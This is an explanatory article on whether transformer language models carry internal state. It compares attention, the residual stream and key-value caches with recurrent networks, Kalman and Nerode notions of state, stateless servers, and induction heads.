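# Do transformer language models have internal state? Attention, selection and memory over the context

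## How a transformer reads a context and generates text

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each item that could come next. The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models, including those behind chat assistants. At every prediction, the model uses an operation called attention to weight earlier parts of the text by their relevance to the current point. A detail from forty pages back can therefore shape the next word while most of the text in between has almost no effect. Competent people disagree about whether this means the model has an internal state, something it carries forward from the text it has already processed, often because they have different parts of the system in mind.

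### From text to vectors

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given *So long and thanks for*, the model in their illustration assigns a probability of 0.44 to *all*, 0.33 to *the*, and less to *your* and *that*. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words. Text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. For example, the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens.

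A model's context consists of the tokens it can draw on at a given step. How it uses them depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed while people use the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them.

A small model is easier to picture, so the example here is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of at most 1,024 tokens. The GPT-2 figures below come from *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026), which uses the model as its reference case for describing language models in terms of control theory.

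Neural networks do arithmetic on lists of numbers, so the model first replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding. It looks up the embedding in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. In GPT-2 small, each row has 768 numbers. The model then adds a second vector of the same length that encodes the token's position, because attention by itself does not account for the order of its inputs. The original transformer computed its position vectors from sine and cosine functions, while GPT-2 learned them in training. Some other designs instead build relative position into the attention operation.

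### Inside the layers

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small and 96 in the largest GPT-3. A forward pass is one run through the whole stack, from input tokens to a next-token prediction.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token position as having a single running vector, the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. After any layer, the vector therefore equals the original embedding plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later one cancels it by adding the negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. They compare the dimensions of the stream to "memory". The comparison is fair, but this is memory across layers, at one position, during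 one pass, which is different from remembering what the text said earlier.

The contents of the residual stream change from the lower layers to the top ones. In a draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) write that the lower layers represent the current token and the top layers usually represent the next token, because the model is trained to predict it.

Each layer has two main parts, a feedforward sublayer and an attention sublayer. The feedforward sublayer processes each position separately, using the same weights for all of them. In GPT-2 small, it expands the position's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to 768. Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. Each position produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what information is relevant to that position,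 the key is compared with other positions' queries, and the value is the content passed on when the match is strong. Each layer makes several such comparisons in parallel, in separate attention heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 small). Each head has its own learned weights, so one can track grammar while another tracks something else.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate attention with the sentence opening *The chicken didn't cross the road because it*. In their simplified example, attention at the position of *it* falls mainly on *chicken* and *road*, the two things the pronoun might refer to. The residual stream at *it* then contains information from both.

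In a language model, a causal mask restricts attention so that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The implementation sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives that position a weight of exactly zero. During training, the network processes a whole passage at once and predicts the next token at every position, so without the mask it could copy each answer from the position to the right.

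Pakniyat proves that, because of the mask, appending a token leaves the vectors at all earlier positions unchanged in every layer. Suppose the chicken sentence continues with *was too wide*. A human reader now knows that *it* meant the road and may well revise their earlier reading, but in the transformer the vector at *it* remains the same unresolved mixture. If the network works out the reference, it does so at *wide* or a later position, by using the old vectors to compute a new one.

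### Generating text one token at a time

A forward pass ends with one vector per position. To continue the text, the model uses only the vector at the last position, which it converts into a score for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities. The surrounding software picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again. In the textbook illustration, adding *all* makes the context *So long and thanks for all*, and the model then gives *the* a probability of 0.77.

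The technical term for this loop is autoregressive generation. Pakniyat writes it as

$$s_{t+1} = \Pi_T(s_t \circ w_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the context at step $t$, $w_{t+1}$ is the new token, the circle stands for appending it, and $\Pi_T$ cuts the result down to its last $T$ tokens if it has grown too long. The cut rarely bites in current models, whose contexts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. What the formula does show is that two separate processes are going on. One climbs through the layers within a single forward pass and is deterministic. The other moves along the text token by token, and any randomness enters there, when the software draws a token. Pakniyat complains that control theorists routinely run the two together, and the same confusion is easy to fall into when the subject is memory.

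In the formula, the only new thing step $t$ passes to step $t+1$ is one token. In practice, the software also stores intermediate results in a key-value cache to avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token.

### Recurrent networks and the origin of attention

The obvious contrast is with the recurrent neural network, the leading architecture for text before 2017. It processes tokens in order and maintains one vector, the hidden state, according to the rule

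$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous step, and $f$ is a function with learned weights. In the basic design, the length of $h$ is fixed, however many tokens the network has read. The network can't access a token again once it has moved past it, so $h$ must hold anything it will need later. To produce *are* and not *is* in *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, a recurrent network must retain the information that *keys* is plural when it updates $h$ at *cabinet*, a singular noun that favors *is*. A transformer at *cabinet* can use the vector at *keys* directly. Recurrent networks undisputedly have state and are the standard example of networks that do.

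Compressing everything into $h$ caused problems, most visibly in machine translation. In the usual 2014 system, one recurrent network, the encoder, condensed the source sentence into a fixed-length vector, and another, the decoder, produced the translation from that vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single vector was the bottleneck. They had the encoder keep one vector for every source word. Before producing each word, the decoder scored all of these vectors for relevance and took their weighted average.

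They trained both designs on the same English-to-French data and measured them by BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with human ones. With training sentences of up to 50 words, the older design scored 17.82 and the new one 26.75. The new design scored 21.50 even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words. The older design got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the new one trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline even at 50 words or more. In one example, the source sentence says that a doctor may admit patients to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker". The older design translated about the first half well but ended with French that means "depending on his state of health".

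Attention came into machine translation in a system that was still recurrent. It computed a relevance score for each source word from that word's vector and the decoder's hidden state. So the choice of what to draw on depended on a state in the ordinary sense, and the intuition that selecting from the past requires a state would have been correct here.

Three years later Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. Their main complaint about recurrent networks was that they were slow. Because $h_t$ depends on $h_{t-1}$, the steps within a training example have to run one after another however many processors are available, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the input (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Attention can process all positions at once. It also carries information from the first word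 to the thousandth in a single step, where a recurrent network needs 999 updates. However, it compares every position with every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the length.

The smaller of the two main models in the 2017 paper trained in 12 hours on eight graphics processors. The larger took three and a half days and scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the best earlier result. Both had an encoder and a decoder. Most language models since then have kept only the decoder, so researchers call them decoder-only.

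During training, a transformer can process all the tokens of a text in parallel because the whole text already exists. When it generates text, it must produce tokens one at a time, because each token is part of the input for the next. Each step therefore still depends on the previous one, but now through the text.

### One puzzle and three boundaries

Suppose a user tells a chat assistant that she is allergic to peanuts, talks about other things for half an hour, and then asks for a noodle recipe. The assistant gives her one without peanuts. One observer says the model has no memory, because it is a fixed function whose weights did not change during the conversation, and it keeps nothing between calls. A second observer says the model must have some internal state that determined what to look for, because it picked out the one remark that mattered from half an hour of talk.

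If the system is a single forward pass, the first observer has the stronger case. The remark about peanuts is in the input, and attention selects it from the text supplied there. The network computes its residual streams, returns its probabilities, and stops. A second run on the same tokens gives the same probabilities, apart from tiny numerical differences, whatever the model processed in between.

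A whole reply can take hundreds of forward passes, and each pass after the first depends on tokens that earlier passes helped to produce. If the third line of a recipe calls for sesame oil, later lines have to fit with it. At the very least, the growing text persists from one pass to the next. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, go further and treat the keys and values of all earlier tokens as a hidden state that gains a row with each new token. On that basis they classify decoder-only transformers as recurrent networks whose state has no size limit. They add that the argument holds even if the software stores none of these vectors and recomputes them each time. Pakniyat also describes the stored keys and values as an internal state. One could fairly object that a quantity anyone can rebuild from the text is a strange sort of memory, but this objection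 concerns the meaning of "state" rather than how the machine works.

The chat service is an even wider boundary, and probably the one most users have in mind. Ronacher (2025), in *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem*, describes how programs communicate with hosted models. With the older style of interface, the user's program resends the entire conversation on every turn, so the remark about peanuts survives because ordinary software kept a copy. OpenAI's newer Responses API can keep the history on the company's servers instead. This changes which computer holds the transcript, but the user sees no difference and the network may be identical in both cases.

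The model also receives text that the user does not see. Providers insert instructions, role markers and descriptions of available tools. Some hide the model's reasoning text or search results, and give the user's program an encrypted block to send back on the next turn. When the model calls a tool, generation pauses while an outside program runs, and the software then appends the output to the context. An assistant can therefore use a fact that appears nowhere in the visible conversation without relying on any memory inside the network.

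The two observers may only have drawn the boundary in different places, so both could be right about the peanuts. They may also disagree about what something has to do to count as state, and agreeing on a boundary would not settle that.

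## What counts as state

Control engineering, automata theory, software and planning all use "state" as a technical term, and their definitions overlap but differ. Even within one field, the definitions can be unsatisfactory. In *State variables*, Powell reviews three of the most-cited definitions in the study of sequential decisions and concludes that none of them defines the concept precisely. One, from Richard Bellman's 1957 book on dynamic programming, describes a physical system "characterized at any stage by a small set of parameters" but doesn't specify which parameters to choose.

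### What the future needs from the past

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, has a more useful answer, which he takes from Newton. Predicting how a set of particles will move requires their present positions and momenta and the forces that will act on them from now on. How the particles acquired those positions and momenta makes no difference. In Kalman's terms, the positions and momenta are the state, the forces are inputs, and anything an observer can measure directly is an output. In general, the state is the smallest amount of information about the past that is enough to predict the past's effect on the future. Predicting the future itself also requires the inputs still to come.

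Lecture notes from Purdue University give an electrical example. If $u$ is the current flowing into a capacitor and $C$ its capacitance, the voltage at a later time $t$ is

$$y(t) = x(t_0) + \frac{1}{C}\int_{t_0}^{t} u(\tau)\,d\tau$$

where $x(t_0)$ is the voltage at the starting time. A capacitor at five volts may have charged overnight or in a second. Either way, the same current from now on produces the same voltage.

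Kalman turns this idea into axioms. He assumes a transition function $\varphi$, which gives the state at a later time from the state at an earlier one and the inputs in between. For a fixed input, it must satisfy

$$\varphi(t_2; t_0, x_0) = \varphi(t_2; t_1, \varphi(t_1; t_0, x_0))$$

In words, if one stops the system at $t_1$, keeps only a record of its state, and restarts it from that record, the system ends up where it would have been without the interruption. Another axiom is that inputs after a given moment can't affect the state at that moment.

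Zadeh (1962), in *General System Theory*, also built his account of systems around state. Goknar, in *Abstract State Space Axioms and State Descriptions in Canonical Form*, credits Zadeh with the first abstract and rigorous definition of state. Goknar's analysis relies on sorting inputs into equivalence classes, the method also used to derive state in automata theory.

### Histories that no continuation tells apart

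In the simplest case, an automaton reads a string of symbols and outputs yes or no. Rabin and Scott treat such machines as "black boxes" with a finite number of internal states, and ask which sets of strings the machines can recognize. To characterize these sets mathematically, they build on work by Nerode, Myhill and Shepherdson. Nerode's *Linear automaton transformations* (1958) is the usual reference for the idea now named after him.

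Two histories, $x$ and $y$, are Nerode-equivalent if the correct answers for $xz$ and $yz$ agree for every continuation $z$. A machine then doesn't need to remember which history occurred, because the difference never affects the correct answer. If the answers differ for some $z$, any machine that answers correctly must be in different states after $x$ and after $y$. It follows that a finite automaton can do a task exactly when the histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and that the smallest automaton that does it has one state per class (the Myhill–Nerode theorem).

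This is close to Kalman's definition, but with strings instead of forces. A 2003 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare makes the link explicit by defining state for any collection of possible signals, whatever produced them. Two signals share a state at a given moment if the same futures can follow both. Applying this definition doesn't require looking inside the system, which is convenient for theory but a problem when studying how a particular machine works.

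### Three machines that read bits

Suppose three machines read a stream of 0s and 1s and print one bit after each. The repeater prints the bit it has just read. The window machine prints 1 if any of the last three bits, including the new one, was a 1. The parity machine prints 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
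| Repeater | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Window machine | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity machine | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

By the fifth bit, the early 1 no longer affects the window machine. It still affects the parity machine, and always will.

Nerode classes group histories by their effect on future outputs. The repeater's future outputs don't depend on its history, so all histories fall into one class. The window machine's future outputs depend on its history only through how recently it read a 1. Given two 0s, it prints 11 if the last bit before them was a 1, 10 if the most recent 1 was one step earlier, and 00 otherwise, so it has three classes. The parity machine has two classes, even and odd, and its output on a single 0 is enough to tell them apart.

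Textbooks often count states slightly differently. In the standard definition for yes-or-no machines, $z$ can be empty, so two histories also belong to different classes if the machine's latest answers differ. The repeater then has two classes, the window machine has four, and the parity machine still has two. Kalman's equations similarly make the output at each moment a function of the state at that moment. The difference is mostly one of convention, so one author can correctly say the repeater has two states while another correctly calls it stateless.

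On both counts, the window machine has more states than the parity machine. Yet it is easier to build in one important respect. It needs only two storage cells in a row. Each new bit goes into the front cell, the bit that was there moves to the back cell, and the bit in the back cell drops out. To print, the machine looks at the new bit and the two stored ones. Every stored bit is a plain copy of an input, and no result of a computation ever goes back into storage, so the machine has memory without feedback. Automata theorists call a machine definite if its output depends only on a fixed number of recent inputs. The equivalent in signal processing is a finite impulse response filter, so called because a single pulse affects the output for a limited time and then stops. (Filters of this kind are linear, so a proper one would average the last three inputs instead of asking whether any was a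 1. The storage is the same.)

Engineers call the contents of those cells state. DSPRelated's *State Definition* counts one state variable for every one-sample delay in a digital filter. The Purdue notes describe a device whose output is its input one time unit late, $y(t) = u(t-1)$. The device has no feedback, but in continuous time its state has infinitely many components, because predicting the output requires knowing the entire course of the input over the last unit of time.

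No fixed window of the last $k$ bits is enough to determine the parity machine's output, however large $k$ is. If one copy of the machine reads a 1 followed by $k$ zeros, and another reads a 0 followed by $k$ zeros, the correct outputs are 1 and 0. But the window contains only zeros in both cases, so any rule that uses only the window gives the same output for both.

A single stored bit solves the problem if the machine keeps revising it:

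$$p_t = p_{t-1} \oplus x_t$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that the stored bit $p$ flips when the new input $x_t$ is 1 and otherwise stays the same. The update computes the new value from the old one and the input, as a recurrent network does with its hidden state.

A machine could also produce the same output without a running tally by keeping the entire input and recounting the 1s at every step, but its storage would have to grow without limit. The window machine could instead use a countdown that jumps to 2 whenever a 1 arrives and otherwise falls by one until it reaches 0. The countdown uses its own previous value, and it needs only three values, one for each class. Two cells have four possible contents, one more than needed, because the back cell makes no difference when the front cell holds a 1. A builder can therefore choose whether to use feedback, except when a task like parity has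 to run in a fixed amount of storage.

Kalman studied this gap between behavior and construction for linear systems. He calls any system that produces a given input-output behavior a realization of that behavior, and he calls a realization irreducible if its state has the fewest possible dimensions. When the behavior doesn't change over time, all irreducible realizations are the same up to a change of coordinates. Larger realizations can contain parts that the inputs can't affect or that don't affect the outputs. Kalman reports that when the behavior does change over time, one realization can sometimes be stable and another unstable, even though both respond identically to every test pulse from rest. We can learn from a system's behavior how much it must remember, but we have to examine its internals to learn whether it keeps a tally or rereads a record.

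### What a component keeps between requests

Programmers look inside a system, and they usually ask about the state of one component at a time. In *Representational State Transfer (REST)*, a description of the web's design principles, Fielding (2000) requires communication between client and server to be stateless. Each request must contain everything the server needs to understand it, and the server can't use context it stored earlier. The client keeps all of the session state.

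Fielding gives three benefits of statelessness. A monitoring program can interpret a request without seeing the ones before it, partial failures are easier to recover from, and the server can free its resources quickly because it stores no state between requests. The drawbacks are that the client sends a lot of repetitive data and the server has less control over how the application behaves.

The past can matter even when a system is stateless in this sense. The parity machine, for example, could be built as a web service. The client keeps the list of bits and sends the whole list each time. The server counts the 1s, replies, and forgets everything. The server is stateless by Fielding's definition, and within a single request it is a stateless function, since its reply depends only on what the client has just sent. But for a user who types one bit and sees one answer at a time, the client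 and server together form a system with two Nerode classes. Older chat interfaces, in which the program resends the conversation on every turn, work the same way.

The layers of a system can also differ in whether they keep state. In a web request, HTTP, which is stateless, runs on top of TCP, which tracks the connection, and TCP runs on top of IP, which handles each packet separately. Whether the internet is stateful therefore depends on which layer is meant.

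After making the server stateless, Fielding adds a cache. If the server marks a response as reusable, the client may keep it and reuse it for equivalent requests. Fielding sees no conflict between the cache and statelessness, and calls the result a client-cache-stateless-server style. He worries that the stored copy may differ from what the server would now send. If the original can't change, this can't happen, and the cache affects only how quickly the answer arrives.

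Network engineers call stored information of this kind soft state. Clark (1988) coined the term in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* for information that makes a system more efficient but that the system can regenerate or replace after a loss. By contrast, the Internet's designers had to protect the information that describes a conversation between two computers, such as the numbers of packets sent and acknowledged, because without those counts the network couldn't tell whether any data had gone missing.

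Suppose the parity server starts keeping a running tally to avoid recounting, while the client still holds the full list. If the server crashes, it requests the list and counts again. The tally is soft state, or recomputable state, meaning carried data that can be rebuilt from a record kept elsewhere. Soft state in a network often expires unless refreshed, and it may be missing or wrong for a while, but a tally rebuilt from the complete list is exactly the same as before.

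Whether to call the tally "state" without a qualifier is partly a matter of taste and partly depends on the question being asked. Kalman's definition covers the information wherever it is, including the server's copy. Someone deciding whether it is safe to restart the server would say that the server holds no state worth worrying about.

### Summaries for prediction

The states discussed so far belong to the machine itself. In planning, an agent often can't see what it cares about, so it has to keep track of what it knows. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes a belief state as a compact summary of an agent's knowledge of its environment, sufficient for the agent's purposes. The term doesn't imply conviction. A belief state can be a set of facts or a probability distribution over possible worlds.

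They illustrate it with guessing games. A player who has learned that a secret number between 1 and 100 is larger than 50 would be silly to guess 25. If the player then learns that the number is also below 75, the belief state is the range from 51 to 74. Another player may have needed six questions to reach the same range, or asked them in a different order, but this doesn't affect what either should guess next. The secret number is the state of the environment, while the range is the player's information about it.

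Mozer and colleagues write the update as $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$ and argue that maintaining a state this way differs from looking up an old remark in the context. The mechanisms do differ, but a sufficient summary doesn't have to be updated step by step. A player with the list of answers could recompute the range before every guess and play just as well. Mozer and colleagues also concede that neither people nor models can track full belief states in general, because the number of possibilities grows too quickly. People use shortcuts, such as settling on one likely interpretation of the situation.

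Computational mechanics, a branch of statistical physics, has a probabilistic version of Nerode's idea called the causal state. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future.

*"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (Shalizi, 2023), an informal notebook that is still updated, uses the even process as an example. In this process, a source has two internal conditions, A and B. In A, it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, staying in A after a 0 and moving to B after a 1. In B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in blocks of even length. To predict the next symbol, one needs to know only whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after an even number, and must be 1 after an odd number.

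Shalizi argues that language models are finite-order Markov models, which predict from only the last $k$ symbols, because they have a maximum context length. No such model can represent the even process exactly. That would take one bit of "persistent state", which he says language models lack. By Kalman's definition this isn't quite right, because the last $k$ symbols are themselves a large state. The models do lack a value that persists from before the window.

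How much this costs in practice depends on the task. For the even process the errors are vanishingly rare, as the predictor is at a loss only when its window contains no 0 at all. With a fair coin, the chance that a 0 is followed by at least 1,000 ones is $2^{-500}$, or less than one in $10^{150}$. The heavier cost is in learning, because a window-based model needs more and more separate rules for longer contexts where the two-condition description is almost trivial. Parity is much less forgiving. If the inputs are fair coin tosses, then as soon as a single bit has dropped out of the window, no predictor can do better than chance. Each 0 in the even process gives the predictor a fresh start, and the parity machine never gets one. (Whether a transformer can compute parity when the whole sequence fits in its context is a separate matter, which depends on its layers.)

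### Four tests

For a language model, it helps to split "does it have state?" into four questions:

1. Does the output depend on past inputs?
2. Is anything carried between steps?
3. Is the carried thing updated from its own previous value?
4. Can it differ when the visible transcript is the same?

The machines above show that the answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The table's entries hold if each machine starts from a known condition and the transcript contains every bit it has read and printed.

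| Machine | Output depends on the past | Carries something | Updates it from its old value | Can differ under the same transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater | No | No | No | No |
| Window machine with two cells | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Window machine with a countdown | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parity machine with one stored bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parity machine that recounts a full record | Yes | Yes | No | No |

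Of the four, only dependence on the past can be settled directly by outside observation. An observer gives the system two different histories, then the same next input, and compares the outputs. The test's result still depends on where one draws the system's boundary, as with the parity server and its user.

Finding out what a system carries requires looking at how it was built. It also matters whether the carried data is the only copy. If the parity machine loses its stored bit, the bit can be recomputed with a minor delay, but only if the inputs were kept.

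It is useful to distinguish storage that only adds, moves or drops entries from storage that calculates a new value from the old one. The formula $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$ doesn't make this distinction, because almost any storage fits it if it is read loosely. The new contents of the two cells depend on the old contents, and so does a conversation that gains a token at each step. Given the same input, two copies of the two-cell machine that start with different contents will match after two bits, while two parity machines that start with different stored bits will differ forever. But losing the starting contents doesn't rule out feedback, since the countdown has feedback and loses its starting value as quickly as the cells do.

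All five machines get a "no" in the last column, including the ones with textbook recurrent state, because anyone who has the inputs can work out what each machine is holding. To get a "yes", a system needs something that the transcript doesn't determine, such as a private random choice, and that can affect a later output. Otherwise it would be one of Kalman's hidden parts, which never affect the output.

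Mozer and colleagues illustrate this by reversing the guessing game. A player thinks of a number between 1 and 100 and answers each guess with only "higher" or "lower". Suppose one player chooses 12 and another chooses 42. If the first guess is 60, both answer "lower" and their transcripts are identical. If the next guess is 30, the player with 12 has to answer "lower" and the player with 42 has to answer "higher". The players' internal states therefore already differed before the second guess, while their transcripts were still the same.

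Good play doesn't prove that there is a secret number. Mozer and colleagues note that a model can play without one by choosing answers that fit its previous answers, which only requires it to track the range that is still possible. In an exchange they print, Gemini 3 (Fast) answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70. No number fits all three answers, so the model wasn't consulting a fixed choice. This is only one exchange, and they suggest that developers may have trained other models to avoid this failure.

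"Visible" also needs a definition. If a model writes 42 in reasoning text that the provider hides, the user's transcript doesn't determine the number, but the full list of tokens does. Under a stricter version of the test, something inside the model passes only if it can differ while every token, including the hidden ones, stays the same. Data that software can rebuild from those tokens fails, and this normally includes the key-value cache.

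## What attention does when it selects tokens

In the peanut example, the second observer saw the model select the right remark and inferred that it had an internal state. Before judging that inference, it helps to work through the calculation behind the selection, which is short enough to do by hand.

### The calculation

An attention head works separately at each position. At position $i$, it compares that position's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$ that the causal mask allows. It turns the results into weights $w_{ij}$ and uses them to average the values $v_j$:

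$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries, stops vectors with many entries from producing extreme scores. In GPT-2 small, $d$ is 64, so the head divides by 8, and dot products of 16, 0 and 8 become scores of 2, 0 and 1. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

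Suppose the three positions with those scores have values of 10, 20 and 30.

| Position | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 10 | 6.7 |
| B | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 20 | 1.8 |
| C | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 30 | 7.3 |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | 15.8 |

The head's output is about 15.8. Position A gets the most weight, but position C contributes more to the output because its value is larger. In a real head, each value is a vector, and the same three weights apply to every entry.

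Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, contrast attention with a fixed linear filter. A filter that averages the last three inputs uses the same weights whatever the inputs are. Attention selects in the sense that it computes its weights from the input.

An attention head gives every visible position some weight, and it selects more sharply when the gaps between scores are larger. If two other tokens score 0, a token needs a score of about 2.9 to get 90% of the weight. If 100,000 others score 0, it needs about 13.7. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Veličković and colleagues that attention over all positions can't stay sharp once the context is long enough, because the scores have a limited range. Picking one detail out of forty pages is therefore harder for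 a head than picking it out of a paragraph, even if the detail matches the query equally well.

The attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. If all three scores in the table fell by 100, the weights would stay the same. A head therefore has no way to register that nothing in the context matched well, which explains some odd behavior in trained models.

### Attention as kernel smoothing

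Statisticians have had a version of this calculation since 1964, when Nadaraya and Watson independently proposed a way to estimate a function at a new point from known inputs and outputs. Their method averages the known outputs, giving more weight to those whose inputs are more similar to the new point, as measured by a kernel function. For example, one could estimate the price of a house by averaging the prices of houses sold nearby, with the most similar houses counting most.

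Shalizi points out in his notebook that attention has the same form. The query corresponds to the description of the new house, the keys to the descriptions of the houses already sold, and the values to their prices. The kernel multiplies the vectors by learned matrices, takes their dot product and exponentiates the result. Each attention head is a smoother with its own kernel. Shalizi credits Tsai and colleagues (2019) with the first published statement of the equivalence, which covers only a single attention operation. The whole network also has feedforward sublayers, and each layer computes new keys and values.

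A kernel smoother needs its list of examples to estimate a house's price, but it doesn't store its estimates, so one estimate doesn't affect the next.

Shalizi also objects to the name "attention". He writes that human attention is selective and depends on the person's current state, whereas this operation gives some weight to everything and depends only on similarity. The objection about state is a little too strong, because from the second layer on, a query comes from a vector that already contains the results of earlier attention. The word *bank* can therefore have different queries in a text about rivers and a text about loans. A head's selection thus depends on something like the model's current state, although the network computes that state from the tokens during the same forward pass.

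### Selection without state, and state without selection

A function can select an item without keeping any state. For example, a function that returns the largest number in a list, given 3, 9 and 4, returns 9 and discards the other two. It is stateless because nothing from that list affects what it does with the next one.

The parity machine, by contrast, has state but doesn't select. Its stored bit is state under any of the definitions in use. Changing any single bit of the input flips the final answer, so every bit counts equally. Neither property implies the other, so we can't conclude that a model has state because it selects well.

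The inference is partly right, however. The largest-item function receives its whole list at once. If the numbers arrive one at a time and the machine must be able to report the largest so far, it has to store something. One number is enough, because the machine's designer knew the question in advance. Choosing what to store is harder for a chat assistant, because the question isn't known in advance. When the user mentions her allergy, she hasn't yet asked for a recipe, and her later question could just as easily be about her sister's name or the weather in Lisbon.

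How much must a system store if it has to be ready for any such question? Suppose it reads $n$ symbols from a vocabulary of size $V$, and only afterwards learns which of the $n$ positions it must report. There are $V^n$ possible sequences. Any two of them differ in at least one position, and the question might concern exactly that position. If the system's memory had the same contents after both sequences, it would give the same answer to both, and one answer would be wrong. The memory therefore needs at least $V^n$ distinguishable contents, which takes

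$$\log_2 V^n = n \log_2 V \text{ bits.}$$

In Nerode's terms, every sequence is its own equivalence class. For a full context of GPT-2 small, the bound is about 16,000 bits, or 2 kilobytes.

The bound assumes that every sequence is possible and that the system makes no mistakes. Real text is partly predictable, so a good compression scheme could use fewer bits, and a system that is allowed some errors could use fewer still. But as long as each new token adds some information that can't be guessed, the number of bits needed keeps growing with the length of the text and eventually exceeds what a recurrent network with a fixed-size state can hold.

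The argument holds wherever the bits are stored and whatever form they take. A plain list of token numbers, at 16 bits each, comes within a few percent of the minimum. So when the assistant uses the remark about peanuts, we can infer that some part of the system kept information about it. That part could be the transcript or the key-value cache. We can't infer that the network kept a running record of what mattered, because it could have worked out the remark's relevance when the question came.

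### Induction heads

Researchers have identified heads in trained models that select tokens by a fairly simple rule. The best known are induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied in 34 transformers. These heads continue repeated patterns. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B.

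One of their examples is the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where *The Dursleys* occurs several times and the tokenizer splits it into *The*, *D*, *urs* and *leys*. The circuit needs two heads in different layers:

1. At the first *leys*, a head in an earlier layer attends to the position just before. It adds to the residual stream at *leys* the information that the previous token was *urs*.
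2. When *urs* occurs again, an induction head in a later layer produces a query that matches the key of a position whose previous token was *urs*. The position of the first *leys* fits.
3. The value at that position identifies the token there as *leys*, and the head's output raises the score of *leys* as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues test for it with repeated sequences of random tokens, where familiarity with the training data can't help. The rule can also make predictions worse. In the same passage, *Mrs* precedes *Dursley* twice before the first mention of *Mrs Potter*, and models predict *Potter* worse after induction heads form than before.

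The heads appear abruptly, after the model has trained on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. To gauge how well each model uses its context, Olsson and colleagues measured how much better it predicts the 500th token than the 50th. The gap rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 over the same period. A gap of 0.4 nats means the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times higher at the later position. One-layer models showed neither change, which is expected if the circuit needs two layers. The researchers also altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token, which removes the need for the first step. With this change, one-layer models also learned to use their context.

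The timing could have another cause, such as a general ability to combine layers that emerges at that point. Removing heads from a trained model gives better evidence. When Olsson and colleagues did this in small models made only of attention layers, almost all the benefit of a longer context seemed to come from the induction heads. They had no such tests for their large models and described the evidence there as correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported removing induction heads from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On a task that involved learning patterns in synthetic token sequences, the two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest became much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. Because the task was artificial, these results don't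 settle how much of a large model's ordinary use of context depends on induction heads.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found that, in a simplified transformer, the training time needed for an induction head to emerge grows with the square of the context length (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025).

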